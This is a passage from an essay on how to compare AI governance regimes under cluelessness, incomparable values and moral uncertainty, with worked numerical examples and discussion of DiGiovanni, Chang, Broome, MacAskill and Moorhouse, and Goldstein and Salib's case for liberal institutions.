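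If the argument succeeds, impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer one regime to another. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. We could still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

### Do the unknown effects cancel too?

Greaves's symmetry is plausible for changes in who is born, where the evidence is symmetrical. DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill as saying that the chance of doing harm through such changes "cancels out against the chance of actually doing even more good than you expected". But DiGiovanni thinks we can't extend this symmetry to considerations we haven't thought of, because discovering one gives us evidence about the rest. If we learned that a treaty on AI had an unexpected drawback, we might reasonably suspect others.

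Robi Rahman, commenting on the argument, welcomed this. If new discoveries tell us which way our estimates are biased, he wrote, we should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions, so it is unclear what the overall correction should be. This seems right about many arguments over AI policy, but it shows only that we have no special reason to assume that unforeseen effects cancel out exactly. Whether the remaining uncertainty could reverse a comparison depends on the case, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that it always could. They think that on any reasonable estimate of the probabilities, spending $100 to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives on average.

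### Acting on a best guess

Another reply is that we have to choose something, so we may as well use our best estimate. Nate Soares compares our position to being told at gunpoint to name a time to the minute. You would name the minute you think most likely, even if you were uncomfortable being so precise. DiGiovanni accepts that we must choose but denies that this gives us an impartial reason for either option. Someone forced to choose between two unmarked doors will pick one without any reason to think it is better.

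Gregory Lewis cites political forecasters, who do better than chance even when they can't list every way events might unfold. He thinks similar judgement should make our guesses about good policy at least slightly informative. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth. Political forecasts concern fairly familiar human behaviour, whereas forecasts about a civilisation run by superintelligent AI would have to cover forces that no forecaster has seen at work. Skilled forecasters' estimates of AI risk already differ by several orders of magnitude.

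Dickens objects that this treats a difference of degree as a sharp divide. Nobody had direct evidence in 2025 that forecasters would do well in 2027, yet it was reasonable to expect that they would. He also points out that mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, so a judgement may be well founded even if we can't explain its basis.

Both comparisons help most where people eventually get feedback, as mathematicians and political forecasters do. People who forecast total welfare in the far future get no feedback. Lewis and Dickens can still say that a weak signal is better than none, but a regime could easily have large effects that a weak signal misses.

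### Where does trust in a guess stop?

If unawareness made all comparisons impossible, it would also affect easy decisions, such as whether to eat a sandwich, which might kill you in a way you have never thought of. Richard Ngo raised a general version of this worry, that even simple decisions involve unknown possibilities and rough models. DiGiovanni answers that comparisons fail when they depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. If you care only about the immediate effects, any sensible way of filling in the details favours eating the sandwich. He thinks different sensible ways give different answers when you count all the consequences across the far future.

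That criterion is clear in principle, but it is hard to say where it starts to apply. Jim Buhler explored this problem in a story for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), where Dickens's essay also appeared. Passengers ride a train towards a land where every preference is arbitrary, and the choice gets harder at each station. At the first, you can refuse to press a button that would certainly make humanity vanish. Later you can stop a superintelligence that is trying to kill everyone, then a group of bioengineers, then a president with nuclear weapons. Near the end, you can try to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

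Each step leaves more room for things to go wrong. If humanity survived an attack, it might become more careful, so preventing the attack could leave it more exposed to a later one. That possibility is hardly a reason to let a hostile superintelligence proceed, but it is harder to dismiss when the attacker is less likely to succeed. Buhler's main character stops following the argument before it reaches any realistic choice, though she can't say exactly where.

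Choices whose important consequences we can foresee can still differ from choices whose consequences we can't, even if the line between them is blurry. Anyone who thinks all real choices are of the second kind must explain why, and a choice between worldwide regimes isn't obviously among the hardest cases. A halt that everyone obeyed would directly prevent some dangerous training runs, while a donation affects extinction only through long chains of events. But a more powerful intervention can also do more damage if it goes wrong.

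Some people think the conclusion is so implausible that one of the premises must be false. When a reader asked DiGiovanni whether giving $100 to an animal charity is better for impartial welfare than torturing one's family and friends, he answered that it is indeterminate. He thinks other moral norms forbid the torture anyway. He argues that we can't simply see which action has better total consequences, because that depends on weighing a vast number of effects. This answer will not satisfy a critic who is more confident that the torture is worse than they are in any premise about idealised selves.

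*Bracketing* lets us accept much of the argument and still have some guidance. We set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In one version, we ask which option is better for each person, ignore the people for whom we can't tell, and add up the remaining answers. That might favour a regime with clear benefits for people alive now. But DiGiovanni objects that it seems arbitrary how we group effects into those we can weigh and those we can't.

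### Would a halt leave less to guess?

One commenter on DiGiovanni's work agrees with much of it and concludes that humanity should stop developing AI. A halt changes the world less than a transition to superintelligence does, so its effects should be easier to predict and steer. People could then look patiently for the considerations they have missed and resume development only when they seemed to have found the most important ones.

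DiGiovanni allows that someone might justify a cautious strategy, such as saving resources until we understand more, without making arbitrary judgements. But he is sceptical of leaving the problem to our successors, because we can't foresee well enough how our actions would affect theirs. The benefits of learning also depend on how much time people would have to learn and act on their discoveries, which is very uncertain. A halt strict enough to last would require institutions the world has never had, so the years it covered might not resemble the present.

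Even so, a halt plausibly has a narrower range of possible results than a race. How much that should count in the halt's favour depends on how one chooses between ranges.

### Slow and fast with an unknown risk

In the invented case, slow scored 0.19 on the fussy valuation and fast scored 0.28, with an extinction risk of 0.30. Suppose slow's score is known exactly, but the evidence is consistent with any extinction risk x from 0.10 to 0.60 under fast. If civilisation survives under fast, the abundant society and the near-best future keep the same relative probabilities as before, so their average value is still 0.40 and fast scores 0.40(1 − x).

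| Extinction risk under fast | Slow | Fast | Better regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.36 | Fast |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.28 | Fast |
| 0.525 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Equal |
| 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.16 | Slow |

Maximality permits either regime, because neither has the higher score across the whole range. A bonus of 0.01 for the slow regime would move the turning point from 0.525 to 0.50, but both regimes would remain permissible.

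*Maximin* selects the regime whose worst possible score is higher. That is slow, at 0.19, compared with 0.16 for fast. *Minimax regret* selects the regime whose largest possible shortfall against the other is smaller. Slow could fall short by up to 0.17, if the risk is 0.10, and fast by up to 0.03, if the risk is 0.60, so this rule selects fast.

The two rules disagree even though they use the same values and the same range of probabilities. Another option is to take a weighted average of the lowest and highest scores, but then someone must choose the weights. In this case, fast ranks higher unless the lowest score gets more than 85% of the weight. Slow has a single score here instead of a range, which is more certainty than anyone could claim for a real halt, but that certainty still doesn't make it better than fast.

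Critics of maximality want more guidance than it gives. Elliott Thornley won first prize in the critiques competition, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). His argument uses options that are not the best under any probability in the range. Suppose a compromise regime scores 0.25 if the risk under fast is 0.10, and 0.165 if it is 0.60, with the score falling steadily in between. Neither slow nor fast scores higher than the compromise at every risk in this range, so maximality permits it. But tossing a coin between slow and fast has an expected score of 0.275 if the risk is 0.10 and 0.175 if it is 0.60, and it scores higher than the compromise across the whole range. If the coin toss is available, we therefore have an impartial reason to reject the compromise.

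This is an exception to the claim that we are never justified in preferring one option. It doesn't help us choose between slow and fast, since each is the best option somewhere in the range. One judge quoted in *Results* made the related point that being best under one probability is weak support for an action that looks terrible under another. The same judge doubted whether people with imprecise probabilities have to prefer the random option. The three judges said their minds had not changed significantly, but two of them were DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

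Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing maximality's yes-or-no verdict with degrees. His example formula divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by half the sum of their widths. Fast's scores run from 0.16 to 0.36, with a midpoint of 0.26, so the result is 0.07/0.10, or 0.7 in Fast's favour. A result of 1 would mean the ranges only just touch.

A judge objected in *Results* that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy, and in this case they matter a lot. If the highest risk the evidence allows were 0.90 instead of 0.60, Vinding's measure would fall from 0.7 to about 0.06. Above 0.95, both his measure and minimax regret would favour slow. People who couldn't agree on one probability would then have to agree on where the range should end, and the most extreme risk they allowed could decide the choice.

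A scale helps narrow the dispute even without the probabilities. On this valuation, evidence that the risk was clearly above or below 0.525 would settle the choice, even if nobody ever learned the exact number. But the turning point is this exact only because each kind of future has a single value, and "a civilisation like today's" covers many different futures. If it were worth 0.2 instead of 0.05, the slow option would score 0.25 and the turning point would drop to 0.375.

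## What if futures cannot be ranked, or moral views rank them differently?

The turning point of 0.525 comes from the fussy valuation, which gives every future an exact score. Under some moral views, certain futures may be impossible to rank, let alone score. Someone who isn't sure which moral view is right also has to combine the fussy scores with those of rival views, such as the easygoing one, under which slow came out ahead. Better evidence about the risk would not solve either problem.

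### No common unit and no ranking

Calling two things incommensurable can mean that no unit measures both, or that neither ranks above the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang separates these ideas in *Introduction*, which opens a 1997 collection on the subject. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a regular pentagon and its diagonal, yet the diagonal is obviously longer. Futures could likewise have an ordinal ranking without a cardinal scale, though that often isn't enough to rank prospects, as the choice between slow and fast showed.

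Chang also points out that every comparison is a comparison in some respect. Apples and oranges seem impossible to compare until someone asks which are better for preventing scurvy. A future in which people govern themselves is clearly better for political liberty than one in which AI systems rule, but it is difficult to say which is better overall.

### A small improvement

Suppose that in one future, Free, people govern themselves but suffer frequent wars and accidents. In another, Safe, AI systems prevent nearly all violence but leave people little say. Even after careful thought, neither seems better. That need not mean they are equally good. Consider Free+, which is just like Free except that elections run slightly better and accidents are slightly rarer. If Free and Safe were equally good, Free+ would have to be better than Safe, but it is hard to believe that such a small improvement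 would make it so. If it doesn't, Free and Safe are not equally good.

This is the *small-improvement argument*. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used it to compare a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Its weakest premise is that neither option is better. One future might be better in a way we can't detect, and our hesitation would then reflect ignorance. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend completeness on other grounds, arguing that the meaning of comparative words guarantees that, of any two things, one is at least as good as the other.

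### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz accepted the argument and concluded that some options are incomparable. He also thought that treating certain things as incomparable is part of valuing them properly. In his view, someone who would consider an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month is not capable of real companionship. Many people may feel the same about selling their vote. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That would be a problem for comparing regimes, because people who grew up in Safe might not share the convention.

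Chang herself thinks options like Free and Safe can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each sculptor slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks one small step in a single respect can't make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this argument repeats the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

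John Broome thinks these cases are vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that Free is better than Safe. Broome argues that this leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose Free and Safe were incomparable, and we improved Free little by little until it was clearly better. Along the way there would be borderline cases, where Safe is definitely not better but it is indeterminate whether the improved Free is better. Broome's *collapsing principle* implies that the improved Free is better in these cases, so they could not be borderline. Since there obviously are borderline cases, he concludes that Free and Safe are not incomparable. But other philosophers have found many apparent counterexamples to the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

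Which of these views is right affects what we may choose. If a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, then choosing either Free or Safe is unjustified when they are incomparable. Amartya Sen requires only that no alternative be better, which permits both. Chang thinks a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, but that parity is enough. If the comparison is vague, it may also be vague which choice is justified.

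When either of two options is permissible, a series of permissible choices can still lead to a worse outcome. Suppose one government replaces Free with a slightly worse version of Safe, and the next replaces that with a slightly worse version of Free. Each move is permissible because the new arrangement is not worse than the one it replaces, yet the country ends up with a worse version of Free than it started with. Chang argues that we can commit ourselves to one of two options that are on a par, which gives us a reason to stay with it. Broome thinks people should stick to their earlier choice unless they are prepared to disown it. Both answers suit one person making career choices better than a country where each new government disowns what the last one did.

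### What a partial ranking can settle

Suppose that only self-government and security matter, and that each has a score out of 100. Suppose also that any weight on self-government from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible, and that security gets the rest.

| Future | Self-government | Security | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 80 | 40 | 56 | 64 |
| Free+ | 82 | 42 | 58 | 66 |
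| Safe | 40 | 80 | 64 | 56 |
| Neglected | 60 | 30 | 42 | 48 |

Free+ is better than Free in both respects, so it *dominates* Free and the weights don't matter. Safe doesn't dominate Neglected, which has more self-government, but Safe has the higher total at every admissible weight. If we count one future as better only when its total is higher at every admissible weight, Safe is better than Neglected, but Free and Safe remain unranked. Free+ and Safe are also unranked, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument. Improving Free by more than 8 points in both respects would put it above Safe.

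The result is a *partial order*, a transitive ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. It rules out Neglected, and also Free if Free+ is available. Broome could accept the same table by treating each weight as one way of making "better" precise. One future is then definitely better than another only if it is better under every weight.

How much we can rank depends on the range of admissible weights. At a weight of 0.75, Neglected scores 52.5 and Safe scores 50, so if that weight were also admissible, we could no longer rank them. People who disagree about the regimes could easily disagree about the range too.

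### Taking the sugar

Incomparability causes further trouble when we don't know which future a regime will bring. Suppose a technical problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and Safe+ is two points better than Safe in each respect.

| Regime | Problem is easy | Problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Free | Safe |
| Sweetened | Safe+ | Free+ |

The sweetened regime gives the same chances of the same kinds of future, each slightly improved. It is better by *stochastic dominance*, since its chance of reaching each level is at least as high as the plain regime's and sometimes higher. But if the problem is easy, the sweetened regime leads to Safe+, which is not better than the plain regime's Free. If the problem is hard, it leads to Free+, which is not better than the plain regime's Safe. We can therefore be certain that the sweetened regime will not turn out better than the plain one.

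In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a version of this puzzle about preferences. He thought we should choose the sweetened option. Philosophers still disagree, but in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) make a strong case that he was right.

They first address an argument from full information. If you knew how the problem would turn out, you would not prefer the sweetened regime, so it seems you needn't prefer it now. But if one bet on a coin gives Free+ on heads and Free on tails, and another gives the reverse, you should be indifferent between them beforehand, even though you know you will prefer one once the coin has landed. So we can't always adopt in advance the attitudes we know we will have later.

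Their positive argument adds an outcome, here called Ruin, that is worse than both Free and Safe in every respect. It uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free | Safe | Ruin |
| B | Ruin | Safe | Free |
| C | Safe | Ruin | Free |
| D | Safe | Free | Ruin |

A and B differ only in which state brings Free and which brings Ruin. Free is plainly better than Ruin and the states are equally likely, so we should be indifferent between A and B. The step from B to C swaps Safe with Ruin, and the step from C to D swaps Free with Ruin, so we should be indifferent at those steps too. By transitivity, A and D are equally good. Both give Ruin in state 3, so we can ignore that state. In the other two states, both give an even chance of Free or Safe, but with the outcomes reversed, so reversing them makes no difference. The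 sweetened regime is the plain regime with its outcomes reversed and then both improved, so it must be better than the plain one.

The argument assumes that we can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome, and that it doesn't matter which of two equally likely states brings the better of two comparable outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson think that denying the second assumption would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities. The weights in the example lead to the same conclusion as the argument, since the sweetened regime has an expected score of 62 at every weight and the plain one has 60.

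Accepting this means violating *negative dominance*, the principle that one prospect can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Suppose that a future called Middle scores 62 for both self-government and security. At every weight, it beats the 60 scored by the plain regime, which is a gamble between Free and Safe. But Middle isn't better than either possible outcome of that gamble, because Free scores 64 at one end of the range of weights and Safe scores 64 at the other.

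In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) show that, given plausible background assumptions, incomparability makes a weak form of negative dominance conflict with another attractive principle, that a prospect is better if it is unambiguously better for some people and equally good for everyone else. They take this conflict as a reason to reject incomparability. Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance instead. In their example, a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday could reasonably be better than an even chance of either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five. The certain job offers more money and more holiday than the gamble does on average, even if it isn't better than either of the other packages. I find it hard to see what is irrational about that preference.

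### Would almost no act be better than another?

The blog post *Incomparability Implies Nihilism* argues that if any outcomes are incomparable, the outcomes of nearly all our choices are. Even a drive to the shop changes who lives in later centuries. Suppose many of those people are incomparable with the people who would have existed otherwise. If it takes a benefit of 50 units to justify replacing one person with an incomparable one, it takes 50 million to justify replacing a million. A drive to the shop doesn't produce that much benefit, and even saving a life might not.

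But this is Hare's puzzle on a much larger scale. As in Greaves's simple cluelessness, the driver has no more reason to expect any given set of people to result from one option than from the other. Driving therefore offers the same chances of the same incomparable futures, plus a small benefit. One commenter on the post made much the same reply.

The post anticipates this and objects that if you learned even one of the replacements, you would stop thinking the trip was good. It adds that knowledge comes in degrees, so any line between effects we know about and effects we don't is arbitrary. The weights in the earlier example suggest an answer to both objections. Suppose one regime leads to Free with probability 0.7 and to Safe with probability 0.3, and another has these probabilities reversed. At a weight of 0.4, the regimes score 58.4 and 61.6, and at 0.6 these scores swap. Improving every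 outcome of one regime by more than 3.2 points would make that regime better at every weight. If one regime led to Free for certain and the other to Safe for certain, the improvement would have to exceed 8 points.

In this example, the improvement needed is 8 points times the difference in probability, which is 0.4. If the probabilities are the same, any improvement is enough. As we learn more about which future each option would bring, the required improvement grows gradually, so we don't need a sharp line.

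The trip to the shop can therefore be worthwhile even if its actual results turn out to be incomparable with those of staying at home. This reasoning helps less with regimes, because people adopt them to make some kinds of future more likely than others. If two regimes differ greatly in the chances they give Free and Safe, only a large benefit can outweigh that difference. And where the evidence about remote effects isn't symmetrical, as in complex cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects don't drop out of the comparison.

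### Averaging across moral views

Now suppose that each moral view ranks every prospect, but we don't know which view is right. The obvious approach is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. If we have credences C₁ to Cₙ in n views, and an option has values v₁ to vₙ on them, its expected choiceworthiness is

C₁v₁ + C₂v₂ + … + Cₙvₙ.

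The formula needs a value from every view. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), crediting MacAskill, explains that any credence in a view on which the possible outcomes are incomparable is likely to leave the total undefined, even for someone who thinks that view is probably false.

The formula also needs a common unit. Each view's values still represent that view equally well if we multiply them all by ten, but doing this to only one view gives it ten times as much influence on the total. The invented case shows how much this matters. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, fast leads by 0.09 on the fussy view and slow leads by 0.05 on the easygoing one. If a unit is worth the same on both views and we have credence p in the fussy one, fast is better when

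0.09p > 0.05(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 36%.

We could instead assume that a civilisation like today's is better than extinction by the same amount on both views. Before rescaling, that gap is 0.05 on the fussy view and 0.6 on the easygoing one. Dividing each view's values by its gap makes fast's lead on the fussy view 1.8 and slow's lead on the easygoing view about 0.083, so fast is better whenever p is above about 4%. Someone who thinks the fussy view has a 20% chance of being right should therefore choose slow under the earlier assumption and fast under this one, although each view ranks all prospects the same way in both cases.

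More generally, if one fussy unit is worth k easygoing units, the credence needed is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09k), which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on k. Under the first unit k is 1, and under the second it is 12.

### Giving every view an equal say

*Variance normalisation*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended, rescales each view's values so that they have the same variance, or spread, across some fixed distribution of outcomes. This is meant to give no view higher stakes than another in general, and it does not require choosing two particular futures.

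If we give the four futures in the invented case equal probability, the standard deviation is about 0.36 on the fussy view and 0.39 on the easygoing one. Fast is then better if our credence in the fussy view is above about 34%. But this threshold depends on the probabilities we choose. With 20% for extinction, 40% for a civilisation like today's, 39% for the abundant society and 1% for the near-best future, it falls to about 16%. Near-best futures are so rare in this distribution that values on the fussy view vary little, so the method scales them up more.

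One can also doubt that every view should have equal stakes. Someone who becomes convinced that digital minds matter in addition to humans would naturally think that more is at stake than before. Variance normalisation would instead reduce the value of everything else to accommodate the new concern.

### Three views in *Better Futures*

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how far the choice of method can change a verdict. They divide credence equally among three utilitarian views. Value is unbounded on the first, bounded above and below on the second, and bounded only above on the third.

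| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the near-best future be as good as the best feasible one and the dystopia as bad as the worst.

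Averaging the table as it stands gives 0.53 for the safety-focused option and about −333 for the upside-focused one. The −10,000 accounts for nearly all of the difference. If the other two views split the remaining credence equally, the upside-focused option would have the higher average only when credence in the view that is bounded above but not below was under about one in 5,000.

The alternative is to compare views in pairs. The unbounded view and the one bounded only above both count bad things linearly, so it seems natural to assume that the worst feasible future is equally bad on both. This requires multiplying all the unbounded values by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so they need no adjustment. The safety-focused option now scores about 170 and the upside-focused one about 1,670. With variance normalisation, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that the safety-focused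 option scores slightly higher.

They reject using the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as the unit of value. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this makes the best feasible future vastly better. If its value must stay at 1, the value assigned to anything of a known size has to shrink, so the unbounded view would lose almost all its influence over ordinary choices just because the universe is large. That seems absurd, and it also counts against the 36% threshold.

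Under the methods they find most plausible, the difference between extinction and the best feasible future counts for more on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. They conclude that a fair way of handling the uncertainty is itself fussy, at least for choices among futures better than extinction. But they add a possible reply, that a supporter of an unbounded view who didn't know what the universe was like would want the most influence in worlds that could contain far more value than ours, perhaps infinitely more. Granting that wish would leave the view with very little influence in our world.

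### A parliament of views

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested avoiding a common unit by imagining a *moral parliament*. Each view gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. If slow and fast were the only options, a simple majority vote would select fast if our credence in the fussy view were above 50%. It would make no difference how much better each option was according to the view that favored it.

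Bargaining can take account of how much each side has to lose. Suppose a compromise regime scores 0.26 on the fussy view and 0.69 on the easygoing one. If the delegates fail to agree, a lottery picks the fast regime with a probability equal to the fussy delegates' share of seats. With the seats divided equally, the lottery's expected score is 0.235 on the fussy view and 0.675 on the easygoing one. Both groups prefer the compromise, as they would with any fussy share between 20% and about 78%. Each group compares the compromise only with gambles on its own scale, so nobody has to convert fussy units into easygoing ones.

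The result now depends partly on the rules of the parliament, as it depended before on the unit. A different fallback, such as keeping the present regime, would strengthen the position of the delegates who liked it most. The rules also have to determine which options are on the agenda and whether delegates may make threats. If no compromise is available, the outcome depends on how many seats each view holds, so a view on which a mistake would be catastrophic gets no more votes than an equally credible one on which the choice hardly matters.

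### Verdicts that don't depend on the unit

The method for ranking Free and Safe works here too. Suppose we can't settle how much a fussy unit is worth, but accept any figure from 1 to 12 easygoing units. Then fast is better if the credence in the fussy view is above 36%, and slow is better if it is below 4%. For credences in between, the ranking depends on which figure we use.

Some comparisons don't require any credences. The four futures rank in the same order on both views, so moving probability from a worse future to a better one raises a regime's score on both. For example, if slow's extinction risk fell from 10% to 5% and the probability of a civilisation like today's rose by the same amount, slow's score would rise by 0.0025 on the fussy view and 0.03 on the easygoing one. Someone who thought extinction better than a civilisation like today's, perhaps because of the suffering in such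 a civilisation, would not consider this change an improvement.

The same approach can settle some choices between slow and fast. If we vary only the extinction risk under fast, fast is better on both views when that risk is below about 25%, and slow is better on both when it is above 52.5%. The assumed risk of 30% falls between these limits, where the choice depends on how much credence each view deserves and on how we compare their units.

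## Can regimes be judged without measuring the futures they produce?

People who can't agree on how to score the futures might still agree on which regime is best at finding and fixing its own mistakes. We trust a laboratory that repeats its experiments and publishes its failures, even though we don't know what it will discover. Perhaps we could also judge ways of governing AI by how they handle mistakes.

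In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib separate the question of which institutions would be best from which outcomes would be best. They expect reasonable people to go on disagreeing about outcomes. For institutions, they favor liberalism, meaning markets under democratic government. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but didn't foresee how markets and voters would respond to them.

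### Do the old arguments still hold?

Goldstein and Salib identify the conditions that each standard argument for markets and democracy depends on, and ask whether those conditions would survive advanced AI, explosive industrial growth and space settlement.

| Argument | What might change | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prices reveal what people know and want | AI could process enough data to plan an economy | Survives, since much of this knowledge emerges only when people make real choices |
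| Trade moves goods to those who will pay most | A few owners might claim space; AI could make bargaining very cheap | Survives, perhaps stronger |
| Competition rewards innovation | New ideas might run out | Survives while there are new ideas |
| Voting pools what citizens know | AI could make individual predictions very accurate | Weaker |
| Leaders who need many supporters provide public goods | Electorates could be far larger | Survives |
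| The vote makes promises to share wealth credible | AI could make revolts impossible, or weapons cheap | Unclear, perhaps stronger |
| Elections correct errors | Policy could be more uncertain, and bad rulers could live longer | Stronger |
| Democracy helps people with different values compromise | There could be many new kinds of minds | Perhaps stronger |

The verdict on public goods seems the least secure. A dictator can stay in power by enriching a few generals. An elected leader needs the support of about half the voters, and building roads and schools costs less than paying each of them. But in *Liberalism Forever*, a Forethought podcast interview, Goldstein and Salib discuss how AI could make autocracy more competitive, since a ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials might need no human supporters. Their argument about public goods is about what elected leaders will do, so it is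 little help if elected leaders lose power to such rulers.

### Voting out mistakes

The argument from error correction depends much less on what voters know than the argument about pooling knowledge does. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government, even if they don't know which policy is best. They can do this without bloodshed because the losers expect to win again later. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will matter more when nobody can predict which policies will work and a bad ruler might otherwise last for centuries.

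A simple model shows what the argument needs. Suppose that a newly chosen government is good with probability q, and that at each election voters remove a bad government with probability d and a good one with probability e. Over many elections, the share of terms with a good government approaches

dq/(dq + e(1 − q)).

If a new government has a 50% chance of being good (q = 0.5), and each election removes a bad government with probability 60% (d = 0.6) and a good one with probability 20% (e = 0.2), then good governments hold power 75% of the time in the long run. A permanent ruler chosen in the same way would have only a 50% chance of being good. If voters removed good and bad governments equally often, the 75% would fall to 50%, and elections would do no better on average than a permanent ruler.

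The benefit therefore depends on voters noticing bad government. If AI assistants kept people content however badly their leaders ruled, d might fall to 0.1, and the share of good terms would fall to a third. Voters may also have little reason to remove a government that harms only those who can't vote, such as later generations or digital minds.

Elections can't correct extinction either. If each bad term carries a 1% risk of extinction, a society with good governments 75% of the time would have only about an 8% chance of surviving 1,000 terms.

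### What counts as an error?

The main attraction of this approach is that the model needs only the labels "good" and "bad". People who can't compare two utopias may still agree that famine and tyranny are errors. If one regime made fewer errors of every kind than another, we could rank them without measuring how bad each error is. But if one makes many small errors and the other makes a few ruinous ones, we have to say how much worse the ruinous ones are, so the size of the gaps between outcomes matters again, as it did for slow and fast.

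Goldstein and Salib's general claim is that liberal institutions have the highest expected value for promoting social welfare. This claim still relies on comparing futures, because it presupposes that expected values exist and that we can rank them. Goldstein and Salib also take welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. They acknowledge that permanent values would be more worrying if welfare consisted of pleasure, friendship or art, because markets might then satisfy people's preferences efficiently and still leave their welfare low.

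Their argument for markets starts from a weaker standard. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no change could help anyone without harming someone else. Checking this doesn't require comparing people's welfare, but a great many allocations meet the standard. In the comments on a 2026 essay by MacAskill, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, one reader suggested that markets without failures would maximise social welfare. Another replied that an outcome can be efficient when one person does wonderfully and eight billion are miserable. Reaching the best outcome through markets may first require a radical redistribution of wealth, and the first reader agreed that redistribution was important. Deciding how much to redistribute requires either comparing people's gains and losses or holding a vote.

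Efficiency is also judged for a given set of people with given preferences. We can't use it to decide which of two regimes is better if they produce different people who want different things.

Designing a democracy raises the question of whose welfare counts. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies, such as capping the AIs' total share of votes or excluding systems that merely do what a human tells them. They say the best remedy depends partly on whether AI systems have welfare that matters morally.

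### Viatopia and the long reflection

In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares us to lost adventurers who don't know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. A viatopia might have abundance, little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. He thinks solving urgent problems one by one isn't enough, because it doesn't give us a way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

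The formal definition of viatopia still relies on measuring the value of futures. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, which means a score of at least 0.5 on MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale. For moral views that reject cardinal value, MacAskill offers a substitute definition that requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

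Goldstein and Salib call proposals like this "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning they sound liberal in the abstract but could turn out illiberal in practice. Suppose a small group with good morals could try to seize power and end democracy. The attempt has a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, and otherwise achieves nothing. Keeping liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it is the only option with any chance of reaching viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option a supporter of viatopia should choose.

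The example is a good reason not to maximise the chance of reaching the threshold, but it doesn't show that MacAskill would favour the coup. He defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so someone can hold that a future is not near-best if a dictator seized power to bring it about, however benevolent the dictator. This protects democracy only on moral views that give weight to how a future is reached. But his practical proposals for Forethought include preventing AI-enabled coups, and Goldstein and Salib themselves describe many of those proposals as liberal.

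Toby Ord and MacAskill earlier proposed a *long reflection*, a period safe from catastrophe in which people would work out what the best society would be. MacAskill has written that this could be worth many centuries. Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies grow, and growth transforms them. Even at 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years. Society might have to block such a change to finish reflecting first, perhaps by banning AI development or space settlement. If reflection doesn't require blocking anything, liberal societies have already been doing it for centuries, and it is unclear what the proposal adds.

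MacAskill now says the reflection might not take long, because superintelligence could do much of the thinking. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if the AI reached conclusions that people rejected. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but if the AI had to persuade them instead, it might have little effect.

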